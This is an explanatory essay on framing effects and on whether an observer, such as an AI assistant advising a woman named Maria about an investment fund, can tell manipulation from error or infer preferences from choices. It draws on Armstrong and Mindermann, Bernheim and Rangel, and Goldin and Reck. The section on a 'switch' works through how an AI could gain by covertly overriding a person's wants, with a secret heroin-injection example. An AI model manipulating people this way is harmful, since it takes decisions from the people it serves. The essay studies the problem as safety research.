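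Maria's assistant can apply the same idea to the fees. If she refuses the fund when the fees come first, she may have assumed that whoever put them there considered them unusually high. If the assistant tells her what similar funds charge, she has less reason to infer this from the layout. If her choice still changes with the order, that inference is a less likely cause. When the assistant varies the layout as a test, Maria may also take each new arrangement as advice. It could avoid this by choosing the order at random and telling her so.

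### One outcome under two descriptions

Information leakage is compatible with a weaker version of the principle, which says that people should choose the same way when two descriptions carry the same information. Bermúdez rejects even this version. He argues that a person can rationally value an outcome differently under two descriptions, even when they know that both refer to the same outcome and they learn nothing from the wording.

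One of Bermúdez's examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play. His fleet cannot sail for Troy because there is no wind, and a prophet tells him that the goddess Artemis will release the fleet only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical because they form a cycle only if the two descriptions count as a single option.

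He defends them by pointing out that people prefer things for reasons, and that a description makes some reasons vivid and obscures others. Someone facing a complicated decision ought to look at it from several sides. If she then values the outcome differently depending on the side she considers, he argues, her valuations are as rational as the process that produced them. He does not defend every framing effect this way. Participants in the classic experiments usually failed to notice that the descriptions were of the same outcome, whereas Agamemnon is fully aware that his are.

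In *Rational framing effects*, preferences are over outcomes under a description, so Agamemnon doesn't contradict himself. The strongest objection comes from Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, who replies that Agamemnon knows both descriptions apply to one outcome, understood neutrally, and that this knowledge undermines the attempt to confine his preferences to the descriptions. Zultan (2022), in a jointly written commentary, offers a simpler account. Agamemnon wants to obey the goddess and does not want to kill his child, so he faces an ordinary, if terrible, trade-off between different aspects of the sacrifice. This seems the better reading, because Agamemnon must eventually do one thing, and two separate valuations of the same death do not determine which.

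The critics' view still doesn't justify dismissing either of Maria's answers as not her own. Suppose she wants to support her nephew's career but also dislikes paying high fees. She thinks about family when he is in the room and about money when she is alone. If Bermúdez is right, both answers may be reasonable as given. If his critics are right, her real preference is the one she would reach by weighing both concerns together, which she may not have done on either day. The assistant would learn more by raising both concerns in the same conversation than by deciding which answer to believe.

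### Three prices for chocolate

In *Three anchorings*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates the general problem with three imagined sales of chocolate. In one, buyers look at the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that amount, and then name the price they would actually pay. Buyers with higher digits tend to name higher prices, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In another, one seller has ordinary manners and the other is very rude, and Armstrong predicts the rude one will get less for the same chocolates. In the last, the sellers behave identically, but one sells delicious chocolates and the other sells disgusting ones.

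In each case, one detail changes and the price changes with it. If buyers offered an average of $12 in one version and $8 in the other, those figures would look the same whether the detail was a number, an insult or a flavour. Yet Armstrong says almost everyone regards the number's influence as a bias, and he expects almost everyone to regard the flavour's influence as a preference. He expects people to disagree about the rude seller. Rudeness does not change the chocolate, but there are arguments for taking a person's manners into account when dealing with them.

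Armstrong estimated the amount of agreement himself without surveying anyone, though few people seem likely to defend letting social security digits influence a choice. The rude seller is even harder to classify than he suggests. A commenter wondered whether a rude seller who was still in business must have excellent chocolate. If buyers reasoned like that, they would treat rudeness as a sign of quality, which might raise the price. Armstrong doubted that they would, since the sale was part of an experiment.

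A frame is supposed to leave the options unchanged, so somebody has to decide what counts as part of an option before calling anything a frame. Taste clearly counts, because delicious and disgusting chocolates are different products, and the digits clearly do not. The seller's manners count if the option is "chocolates from someone who insulted me" but not if it is just "chocolates". Grüne-Yanoff quotes the economist Michael Bacharach, who wrote that the extensionality principle applies only "after resolving a question about what it is rational to care about".

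Nobody has found a generally accepted rule for deciding when a choice that changes with its presentation is reasonable. The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as the same if it would be irrational to prefer one to the other, but applying this rule requires already knowing which preferences are irrational. Grüne-Yanoff considers Sher and McKenzie's test useful for judging particular experiments, but objects that it gives no general account of when a listener is entitled to draw a conclusion from a speaker's wording.

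A flip therefore counts against a choice only after someone has judged that the frame should not have mattered. Maria's assistant makes this judgement by labelling her nephew's presence a frame, and a wrong label can badly distort its estimate of the probability of manipulation. In an invented example, 60% of manipulated people flip, while 10% of unmanipulated people flip by mistake and another 20% flip for a good reason. An assistant that left out the good reasons would divide 60 by 10 and get a likelihood ratio of 6, which would raise a 5% probability of manipulation to 24%. The correct ratio is 60 divided by 30, or 2, which raises it to a little under 10%.

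Armstrong is hopeful because people often agree about what is a bias and what is a preference. But his examples suggest that they agree least when the influence is social. A nephew who sits beside his aunt while she decides is more like the rude seller than the social security digits. Some people would say that his presence should not affect a financial decision, while others would say that family relationships are part of any decision about family money.

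### Cues that someone has planted

A person can respond reasonably to a frame and still be manipulated. Listeners rely on a speaker's wording because it usually reflects something the speaker knows or believes, and a manipulator can use the same wording when the facts do not support it.

Suppose honest advisers can describe a fund either by its annual fee or by the share of the money that stays invested. They use the more flattering description for 80% of cheap funds and 30% of expensive ones. If Maria initially thinks the fund is as likely to be cheap as expensive, hearing the flattering description should raise her estimate of the chance that it is cheap from 50% to about 73%. A seller on commission uses the flattering description for every fund, so hearing it from him is no evidence that the fund is cheap, and her estimate should stay at 50%. If Maria mistakes him for an honest adviser,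 she will reason soundly from true statements and still arrive at 73%, because she is wrong about how he chose his words.

People seem to choose persuasive words naturally. In unpublished experiments, Sher and McKenzie showed participants the disease problem with every outcome stated in full, asked which programme they preferred, and then had them describe both programmes to a committee that would choose between them. Although nobody had told them to persuade the committee, 81% of those who preferred the sure option described that option in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Their wording revealed something about their preference, which helps listeners who share the speaker's aims but can mislead others.

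Listeners can defend themselves to some extent by considering why someone is presenting a choice in a particular way. In *The Intentional Selection Assumption*, Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021) propose that people may assume that whoever offers them a set of options chose it on purpose, and may draw conclusions about that person's goals. Two experiments support the proposal. If Maria knew about the seller's commission, she could reason this way and discount his description. She is less likely to do so if, like the people pouring water, she does not realise that the wording is influencing her.

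Planted cues also limit what the assistant can learn by telling Maria what similar funds charge. If she switched because of what she inferred about the fees, this information should make her less likely to switch, whether the cue was honest or planted. To tell which it was, the assistant has to look beyond her choices, for example by checking whether the fund really is cheap for its type and whether the seller describes his expensive funds in the same flattering way.

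## Can an observer who does not know how rational a person is tell manipulation from error?

Maria's assistant has seen only a few of her choices, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record would not settle whether someone manipulated her. An observer who does not know how rational a person is cannot tell from behaviour alone what the person wants, and so cannot tell which choices went against those wants.

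### One equation with two unknowns

A policy describes what a person would do in every situation. Maria's policy covers whether she would buy the fund with the fees in small print or at the top of the page, alone or with her nephew, tired or rested. It also covers what she would do under threat or after months of persuasion. Her reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. The planner is the process that turns what she wants into what she does. It includes her reasoning, biases, lapses of attention and weakness for flattery.

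In symbols, where *p* is the planner, *R* the reward function and π the policy:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward function compatible with a policy if the two together produce that policy. The observer wants to know the reward function but sees only the policy, which is like trying to work out one of two numbers from their sum.

The result assumes that the observer already knows the entire policy. No real observer could, but the assumption makes the result stronger because it means more data wouldn't help. An assistant that knew Maria's policy could predict every flip in advance, whatever the layout or the company, so it would learn nothing from watching her flip again. Any two compatible pairs also predict each flip equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1 and their relative odds never change, however many flips the assistant sees. Armstrong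 makes the same point in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, where he notes that explanations predicting the same behaviour never change in relative probability.

The likelihood ratio of about 1.5 from the restaurant study does not contradict this. Russo and colleagues ran the experiment, so they knew which choices they had tried to steer without inferring it from the choices themselves. They also assumed that they could trust each participant's earlier answers.

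### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The central theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy, which proves the theorem. If someone claims that Maria wants only to lose money as fast as possible, every choice she ever makes will fit that claim, given a planner that ignores this wish and makes her act exactly as she does.

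Some ambiguity about rewards arises even with perfectly rational people. Doubling every reward leaves their behaviour unchanged, but this ambiguity is harmless because the ranking of the options stays the same. Other ambiguities are more serious, though experiments can sometimes resolve them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models in which people choose partly at random. In these models, an analyst can always fit the observed behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. These rewards can give wrong predictions when the environment changes, so an experiment that changes the environment may expose the mistake. Ambiguity about rationality can survive such experiments, because a suitable planner can match whatever the person does in each new environment.

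An AI system that acts on a guess about the reward function can do a lot of harm. Regret is the difference between the best reward available and the reward actually achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an AI does without knowing the reward function, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible. Suppose that buying the fund is worth either 1 or −1 to Maria, and that declining it is worth the opposite. An assistant that picks one option risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0 and its expected regret is 1 in either case, and no strategy has a better worst case without further information.

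### Explanations built from the behaviour itself

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three compatible pairs, which they call degenerate, that anyone could construct from a policy without understanding the person. In the first, Maria wants nothing, so her reward is zero for everything, and her planner just outputs her behaviour. In the second, she is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, so each apparent mistake is exactly what she wanted. In the third, she is perfectly irrational. She loses a point for whatever she does, and her planner always picks the worst action.

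They also show how to reverse a sensible explanation. Suppose Maria dislikes high fees and avoids them, except when she overlooks the small print. Now suppose that she likes high fees just as much as she was supposed to dislike them, and that her planner aims at the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel out. If −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, then

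(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

This mirror-image Maria wants to pay high fees, but her planner works against her, so she refuses expensive funds when she notices the fees and buys them only when the small print hides the fees. Her behaviour is the same as before, but an assistant that served her supposed wishes would look for the highest fees it could find.

### Why choosing the simplest explanation does not help

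Scientists often use Occam's razor to choose the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could separate the two theories, so a physicist can use either one to make predictions. With preferences, however, the choice of explanation matters a great deal, because explanations that predict the same behaviour can lead an AI system to take opposite actions.

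Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs something. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only one short extra step, applying the planner to the reward function, to output the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But each degenerate pair is just the policy with a few lines of code around it, so it must be almost as simple as any pair can be:

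K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

Here K is the complexity and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language. Reversing the signs also takes very little code, so a sensible pair and its sign-reversed version have nearly the same complexity.

The proofs of both results assume a language that can express these operations briefly. Some such assumption is necessary, because someone could design a language in which a single symbol stood for the sensible pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem, although for two of the degenerate pairs the argument requires a planner that can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone fails too, because each degenerate pair makes at least one of them trivial. In an introductory note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned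 any values whatsoever…*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah cautions that the proof does not clearly extend to every technique machine-learning engineers use to favour simple models, though he thinks it suggests those techniques would fail too.

The last step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a sensible pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They cannot prove this because nobody has defined those judgements precisely. They argue that a sensible pair must contain a lot of detail about people's mistakes, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. The degenerate pairs need none, because they treat every action as equally good or equally bad. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing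 an argument, so any particular sensible pair reflects choices that the behaviour does not determine. Thousands of years of thought about rationality have also not produced a simple method for finding a sensible pair.

These arguments show that a sensible pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the shortest program for human behaviour, which is itself complicated. If brains produce behaviour through something like wanting and planning, that program might contain the sensible pair, and simplicity might then slightly favour the pair. Even a slight advantage could matter, because the standard way of turning complexity into probability halves the probability for each extra bit. An advantage of ten bits would favour the sensible pair by about 1,000 to 1. Nobody has shown whether the sensible pair is more or less complicated, or by how much.

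Reviewers for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, raised a similar concern in their published reviews. One thought that the submitted version had not justified its assumption about complexity, but found the response to the reviews convincing enough to raise the paper's score. The same reviewer considered the result about simplicity much more original than the theorem that leaves simplicity out. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment on people.

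### A switch that changes what a person does

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply their model to manipulation. They add a switch that an AI system can set at the start. With the switch off, the person follows her usual policy, which they assume is the best one for her reward function. With it on, she follows the best policy for a different reward function, which the AI has chosen. The switch can represent anything from a manipulative advertisement to coercive brain surgery. For Maria, it could represent her nephew's arrival.

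The example considers two possible planners. One is rational throughout, while the other is rational only when the switch is off and produces the new behaviour regardless of what the person wants when it is on. There are also two possible reward functions, one that stays the same and one that changes with the switch. A rational planner with an unchanged reward function does not fit, because it predicts the same behaviour in both positions. The other three combinations do:

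- The person is still rational, and what she wants has changed.
- The switch has overridden her, but by luck it makes her do exactly what her changed reward function recommends.
- The switch has overridden her, and she is acting against a reward function that has not changed.

To illustrate the problem, Armstrong imagines an AI that can secretly inject someone with heroin. The person chooses more heroin after an injection and a feast otherwise. Heroin is worth 1 in pleasure and the feast 1/3. In enjoyment, which here means pleasure that people would generally endorse as genuine, heroin is worth 0 and the feast 1/2. The changed reward function counts pleasure after an injection and enjoyment otherwise.

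Three explanations fit the same behaviour. If the person is rational and has the changed reward function, injecting is worth 1 and not injecting is worth 1/2, so an AI that serves this person should inject the drug. The same is true if the drug forces the choice but the choice happens to suit the changed reward function. If the person's enjoyment is what matters throughout, injecting is worth 0 and the AI should leave the person alone.

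The opposite explanation also fits the behaviour, though hardly anyone would accept it for heroin. Perhaps the person always wanted pleasure but cannot pursue it without the drug. The planner would then be rational after the injection, but without it would produce a feast whatever the person wanted. Injecting would be worth 1 and not injecting only 1/3, and the person's preferences would be overridden when they did not have the drug.

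Treating the behaviour after an intervention as genuine is less absurd in other cases. Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider operates a switch, and then presses another. The switch might stand for brain surgery, a change in what gives the agent pleasure, or release from annoying social obligations. In the last case, the behaviour after the switch would be the genuine one.

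### What the result means for Maria

The table applies these explanations to Maria. Each predicts that she will agree to the fund when her nephew is in the room and refuse it when she is alone.

| What Maria wants | How she chooses | What her assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| The fund when her nephew is there, but not when she is alone | Rationally both times | Follow the answer that fits the company she is in |
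| The same | Rationally when alone, but she agrees to anything he suggests, which happens to suit her | Follow the answer that fits the company she is in |
| Never the fund | Rationally when alone, but she agrees to anything he suggests | Decline |
| Always the fund | Rationally when he is there, but anxiety makes her refuse when alone | Buy |
| Nothing | Her actions do not depend on any wants | Either |

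Only the last explanation is plainly absurd. The explanation that she always wants the fund leads to the same conclusion as the mirror-image reading, but it doesn't need a planner that works against her. It assumes that she is too nervous to invest without a relative beside her, as many people are. The assistant could therefore rule out every bizarre planner and still not know whether to buy or decline.

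### Defining manipulation by regret

Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI's action overrides a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret. In the heroin example, if enjoyment is what matters, the person who has had the injection gets 0 when a feast would have given 1/2, so the regret is 1/2. If pleasure is what matters throughout, the person without the injection gets 1/3 when heroin would have given 1, so the regret is 2/3. The definition can therefore count either person's reward function as overridden, depending on which reward function the observer has already assumed.

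Even knowing the correct reward function would not be enough for an observer to tell manipulation from error. Suppose the assistant knows that Maria dislikes the fund and that buying it makes her worse off by 1/2. Her regret is 1/2 whether her nephew distracts her from the fees or she misses them because she is tired. Regret measures how much she loses, but not who caused the loss or whether they intended it.

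Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a related flaw in their definition, which has no natural zero or default against which to judge an AI's influence. An AI that fails to make someone perfectly rational therefore also counts as overriding them. An assistant that said nothing while Maria made an ordinary mistake could get the same score as one that tricked her into it. They say the main problem is that their model does not yet capture ideas such as "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

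Armstrong has also suggested asking whether a person's behaviour still depends on what they want. An incompetent investor with different goals would make different bad investments, while someone whose preferences an AI had overridden would do the same thing whatever their goals were. This test is closer to the ordinary distinction between error and manipulation, but it does not separate them completely. If Maria is too tired to read about the fees, her choice does not depend on how much she dislikes them, even though nobody has manipulated her. The observer would also need to know what she would have done if she had wanted something else, which cannot be learned from her actual policy.

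Uncertainty about the reward function can even give an AI a reason to manipulate. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that a person's wants will stay the same if it uses the switch, and thinks there is a 1% chance that they will change to match her new behaviour. Her present life is worth 0.5 to her. The AI can choose the new behaviour, so it picks a goal that is very easy to achieve and hardly interferes with her existing ones. If her wants change, the result is worth the maximum of 1, and if they do not, it is worth 0.499. Using the switch has an expected value of

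0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.499 ≈ 0.504

This is more than 0.5, so the AI uses the switch even though it is almost certain that she does not want the new goal.

If the person is not fully rational, the AI can benefit from overriding her even when it is certain what she wants, because it can make her pursue her own goals perfectly. An assistant designed to protect Maria from bad investments might therefore control her decisions more thoroughly than her nephew could. To rule this out, its designers would have to give weight to her making her own decisions, as well as to the results.

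### Why people can still judge each other

An obvious objection is that people infer each other's preferences all the time. Someone who watches a friend shop can often guess what the friend likes. The friend will often agree with the guess, and it helps predict what the friend buys next. This seems to be what Armstrong and Mindermann say is impossible.

Armstrong replies in *Is my result wrong?* that both claims are correct. People interpret others using evolved mental machinery that varies little from person to person, so two observers tend to reach similar conclusions about Maria, and she tends to reach similar conclusions about herself. They agree because they share normative assumptions about what counts as rational or wanted, and behaviour alone cannot establish these assumptions. An AI system without those assumptions could predict Maria perfectly and still have no reason to prefer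 their explanation to its mirror image.

One commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* argued that such assumptions are easy to supply. He had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which he thought was enough to reject any theory that he wanted to be stabbed. But the mirror-image theory also predicts the sandwich, and the example rules it out only if we already assume that people usually avoid what they don't want. Armstrong agreed that simple rules like this can exclude particular absurd explanations, but argued that so many others would remain that an engineer who kept adding rules would end up specifying the person's preferences by hand. The commenter doubted that so many rules would be needed, and neither had worked out a list that could settle the question.

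Shared assumptions are also least reliable in some cases where an observer would need them. *Is my result wrong?* notes that they work best in typical situations, and an AI system could create situations that nobody has met before. The assumptions also vary between cultures. The paper cites a study by Miller, which found that Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. Two such observers might disagree about whether Maria's purchase reflected her character or the influence of her nephew's presence.

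Programmers can introduce their own assumptions without noticing. Armstrong's example is a system that detects clickbait, headlines that attract clicks for articles people would not really want to read. Programmers train it by collecting examples and adjusting the system until its results look right. They have to judge for themselves what readers really want, because anyone going by clicks alone would conclude that readers want clickbait. A manipulation detector trained on labelled examples would depend on its programmers' judgements in the same way. Armstrong sees nothing wrong with this where people broadly agree, but he expects such systems to work poorly in unfamiliar situations.

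Asking Maria what she really wants would help only if the assistant had some reason to trust her answer, which is also part of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values vary even with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases.

### Looking inside the person

Some critics think Armstrong goes too far when he treats preferences as an interpretation. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he says that attributing preferences to someone is a way of looking at them that people adopt for a purpose, and that preferences feel like plain facts because everyone adopts this view so readily. A commenter, Veedrac, replied that he really does prefer a happy life to one of agony, and that anyone who denied this would be wrong about the world. He compared preferences to temperature. Some things are objectively hotter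 than others, whether a scale assigns higher numbers to hotter things or to colder ones.

The objection is reasonable, but it appeals to feelings and mental states, while the theorem is about behaviour. Both could be right if evidence from inside a person's head can show what behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as though his were stronger. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. She stays in the hand, which makes sense if she wants money and trusts the cards, but also if she wants to lose and trusts Bob's confidence. The steps of her reasoning could show which is true, because she calculates the odds from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second.

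This works only if the observer can tell what role each part of Maria's reasoning plays. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes knowing how a mind works from knowing what its parts mean. An observer might map every connection in her brain and still have to decide which parts to label "preferences", "beliefs" or "choosing actions". This allows a new form of the degenerate pairs, in which the observer labels almost everything "choosing actions" and practically nothing "preferences".

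Armstrong suggests adding assumptions about how the parts behave, for example that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, or that sudden changes in preference accompany personal crises. If preferences change slowly, Maria's wishes probably don't reverse every time her nephew enters the room, unless his company is part of what she values. Ruling out such reversals would remove the first two explanations in the table, but the assistant still could not tell whether he talks her into a fund she dislikes or gives her the confidence to buy one she wants.

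Assumptions about rationality can also be too weak to reveal much about a person's preferences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that a person learns to choose well enough for their average regret to shrink towards zero over time. From this, an observer can work out which action the person prefers in each situation, but not, in general, how they rank the alternatives. Even that conclusion depends on assuming that practice brings the person closer to what they want, and a manipulator present throughout the learning period could make that assumption false.

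## Which assumptions let an observer recover preferences from changing choices?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer can infer what people want from their behaviour only by making normative assumptions. Economists face a practical version of this problem because they usually judge whether a policy makes people better off by what those people choose, and this method gives conflicting answers when choices depend on presentation. Several economists have therefore tried to find out how little an observer needs to assume to recover preferences from such choices.

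### Rankings that no choice contradicts

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes, roughly, that option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The paper shows that, under weak assumptions, these rankings never form a cycle. The rule never treats a person's choice as a mistake, and no rule with that property can rank more options.

Suppose Maria can put her savings in her nephew's fund, in a cheap index fund that follows the stock market, or in her current account. She picks her nephew's fund when he is there and the index fund when she is alone. She never picks the current account when either fund is available. Both funds therefore rank above the current account, but the rule cannot rank the funds against each other.

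A single contrary choice cancels a ranking, which is a drawback if somebody may be interfering. If Maria had always preferred the index fund, her nephew would need to talk her into his own fund only once, and the rule would no longer rank either fund above the other.

### Deleting a suspect choice

Bernheim and Rangel allow "refinements", where an analyst leaves out choices made in situations there is good reason to distrust and applies the rule to the rest. If Maria's assistant leaves out the choice she made during the afternoon with her nephew, the index fund ranks higher, but if it leaves out the choice she made on the day she was alone, his fund does. The assistant cannot justify leaving out either choice from the two choices alone, because each contradicts the other equally.

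The justification for discounting one of Maria's choices has to come from evidence about how she made it. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, mention eye-tracking and web browsing records as ways to support a theory of how someone decides. The assistant would have a reason to discount Maria's choice if a camera showed that she never looked at the fees, or if she said right afterwards that the fund was free. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, cite the supermarket tax experiment as research that used a refinement, since an analyst can plausibly trust purchases that shoppers made when they could see the full price. They see little reason to trust any one frame when choices depend on a default or on the order of the options.

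A manipulated choice is a poor guide to what the person wants, so it may make sense to delete it. But the assistant must first know that the choice was manipulated. If its only evidence is that Maria's answers differ, it can't delete the answer she gave with her nephew beside her without assuming that he manipulated her, which is what it was trying to find out. A record of his commission, or a message in which he plans to hide the fees, would be independent evidence.

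Coercion requires a different correction. If the nephew threatens to stop visiting Maria unless she buys the fund, her choice may accurately show whether she prefers buying it to losing his visits. The assistant would be wrong to record it as a choice about the fund alone.

### People who choose against the frame

Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires the same person's choices in several frames. But researchers often see each person choose only once, and when they ask twice, the order of the frames can affect the answers. Goldin and Reck show what an observer can still learn from a group in which each person chooses once between two options, in one of two frames.

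Their example is an American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up if they wanted to join the company pension plan, and 49.1% took part. After that, the firm enrolled new employees unless they opted out, and 85.9% took part. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- The frame affects what people choose but not which option they prefer.
- The frame a person gets is unrelated to what that person would choose in either frame, as random assignment would ensure.
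- Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

The last assumption leaves only three kinds of employee. Some would join under either system (call their share *A*), some would stay out under either system (*N*), and some would follow the default (*F*). When employees have to sign up, only the first kind join. When enrolment is automatic, the followers join too. If Y₀ is the share taking part when they must sign up and Y₁ the share taking part when enrolment is automatic, then

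Y₀ = A

Y₁ = A + F, so N = 1 − Y₁

The consistent choosers are those who would join under either system and those who would stay out under either. The share of them who prefer to join is therefore

A / (A + N) = Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁)

With the firm's figures, this is 0.491 / (0.491 + 0.141), or 77.7%. Consistent choosers make up 63.2% of employees, and the other 36.8% follow the default.

The method works because some people choose against the frame. An employee who fills in the form to join, or who opts out, cannot be following the default. Under these assumptions, that employee must be a consistent chooser, even though the researchers saw only one choice.

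### How safe the assumptions are

Employees hired before and after the change had similar ages, incomes and other recorded characteristics, which supports the assumption that the frame was unrelated to what they would choose. The assumption that the default did not affect their preferences is more doubtful, because people can read a default as advice. Goldin and Reck think employees at the firm were unlikely to have done so, since those who had not been enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the new default rate. However, *Who is easier to nudge* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) studied pension plans at ten large companies and found evidence consistent with defaults changing the contribution rate that employees preferred. If automatic enrolment has a similar effect, some of the 36.8% had learned something or changed their minds.

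Participation rose in every group that Goldin and Reck could distinguish by age, pay, sex and race, as it should if the frame pushes everyone the same way. But a rise in the total could hide a few contrarians, who would join if left alone but opt out if the firm enrolled them. The formula counts them as consistent choosers, split equally between wanting to join and not wanting to, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If there may be contrarians, 77.7% is only a minimum for the share of consistent choosers who wanted to join. In the extreme case, everyone who opted out was a contrarian, and all the consistent choosers, who would then make up 35% of employees, wanted to join.

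Contrarians, who do the opposite of what a frame encourages, also make it possible for a majority to choose an option in each frame even though most people prefer the alternative. Suppose 55% choose an option in the unfavourable frame and 60% in the favourable one. This could happen if 15% always choose it, 45% follow the frame and 40% are contrarians. If the followers and contrarians would all be better off with the alternative, only 15% of people prefer the option.

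The assumption about consistent choosers fails if a bias affects them in both frames. Some employees might stay out of the pension plan under either system only because they overvalue having cash now, and the formula would count them as preferring to stay out. Goldin and Reck looked for signs of this by comparing groups of employees. Employees had to stay two years to keep the firm's contributions, so anyone expecting to leave sooner had a good reason not to join. Groups whose members tended to stay also had a stronger estimated preference for joining, and this relationship accounted for over 90% of the variation between groups. This supports the assumption but does not prove it, because young and low-paid employees may be both more likely to leave and more tempted by cash.

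### What the people who flip would prefer

The formula gives no information about the preferences of the 36.8% of employees who follow the default. The share of all employees who prefer to join is 49.1% if none of these default-followers do and 85.9% if all of them do. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about how susceptibility to the frame relates to what people want.

The simplest assumption is that people whose choices change with the framing have the same mix of preferences as people whose choices don't. Goldin and Reck call this consistency independence. Their own data are evidence against it. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer joining. The table shows how the estimates change with the assumption.

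| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They are no keener to join than consistent employees | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of the same age, pay, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
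| They follow the default because the choice matters too little to them to be worth the effort | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The last estimate is lowest because people who care little about a choice tend to be more evenly divided about it. All three precise estimates suggest that most followers would rather join, but the data alone are consistent with any share from none to all.

Other studies suggest that people who follow a default differ from those who don't. De Bresser and Knoef (2025), in *Different defaults affect different groups differently*, ran a randomised survey experiment in the Netherlands in which people could keep, suspend or double their pension contributions. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share choosing it by 22 percentage points, and making a three-year doubling the default had a similar effect. *Heterogeneous Default Effects on Retirement Saving* (2019), a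 working paper on the experiment, reports that the starting share for each option was below 10%.

The two defaults influenced different people. The suspension most influenced those with low incomes and high pension entitlements, who plausibly had more reason than most to want it. The doubling most influenced patient people, non-procrastinators and, especially, impulsive people. Susceptibility therefore seems to depend partly on what the default offers, so it is risky to assume that it is unrelated to preference. An observer who learned how easily Maria follows one default also could not safely assume that another would affect her as much.

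Some people follow a default even when it probably doesn't suit them. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* describes an employer that matched only contributions above 12% of pay, so stopping at exactly 12% was probably a poor choice. The employees who stayed there earned about a third less than expected from their contribution rate. Low income seems to go with difficulty making an active decision in this case, so assuming that these employees shared the preferences of better-paid colleagues who opted out could misrepresent what they wanted.

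An experimenter can learn more by changing how easily people are swayed. Goldin and Reck suggest, for example, making some participants memorise a ten-digit number while they choose, which should make them rely more on the frame without changing what they want. They illustrate the method with invented figures for customers deciding whether a company may use their data:

| | Allow it when they must opt in | Allow it unless they opt out | Consistent choosers |
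|---|---|---|---|
| Harder conditions | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| Easier conditions | 45% | 50% | 95% |

The easier conditions make another 20% of customers consistent, but the share of all customers who are consistent and want to allow the use of their data rises only from 40% to 45%. So a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to allow it, compared with 53% of those who were consistent even under the harder conditions. An observer can therefore learn what some of the easily swayed customers want, but not what the 5% who are still inconsistent want.

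Researchers can also show people their inconsistent choices. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, pointed out choices that conflicted with standard principles of rational choice, and let the students reconsider. On average, the new choices conformed better to almost all of the principles. Maria's assistant could similarly show her both answers and ask which she stands by. But that conversation also frames the choice, and if her nephew is sitting beside her, he can influence her answer.

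### When choices can identify the best frame

An assistant has to present Maria's options somehow, so it may be enough to know which presentation would help her choose well. Benkert and Netzer examine when an observer can work this out. They assume the observer knows how a person's preferences and the frame together produce her choices. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the observer knows the planner and lacks only the reward function.

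Suppose Maria's true ranking of four funds, from best to worst, is C, A, B, D. A website shows two of them on its first page and two on its second, and some funds may be closed to new investors. She picks the best open fund on the first page and turns to the second page only if both funds on the first are closed. When A and B are on the first page, her choices over time show that she prefers A to B and C to D. When A and D are on the first page, her choices show that she prefers A to D and C to B. Together, these comparisons imply that A and C are her top two, so the website should put them on the first page. Her choices so far don't show which of the two she prefers, but the website doesn't need that information because she will compare them herself.

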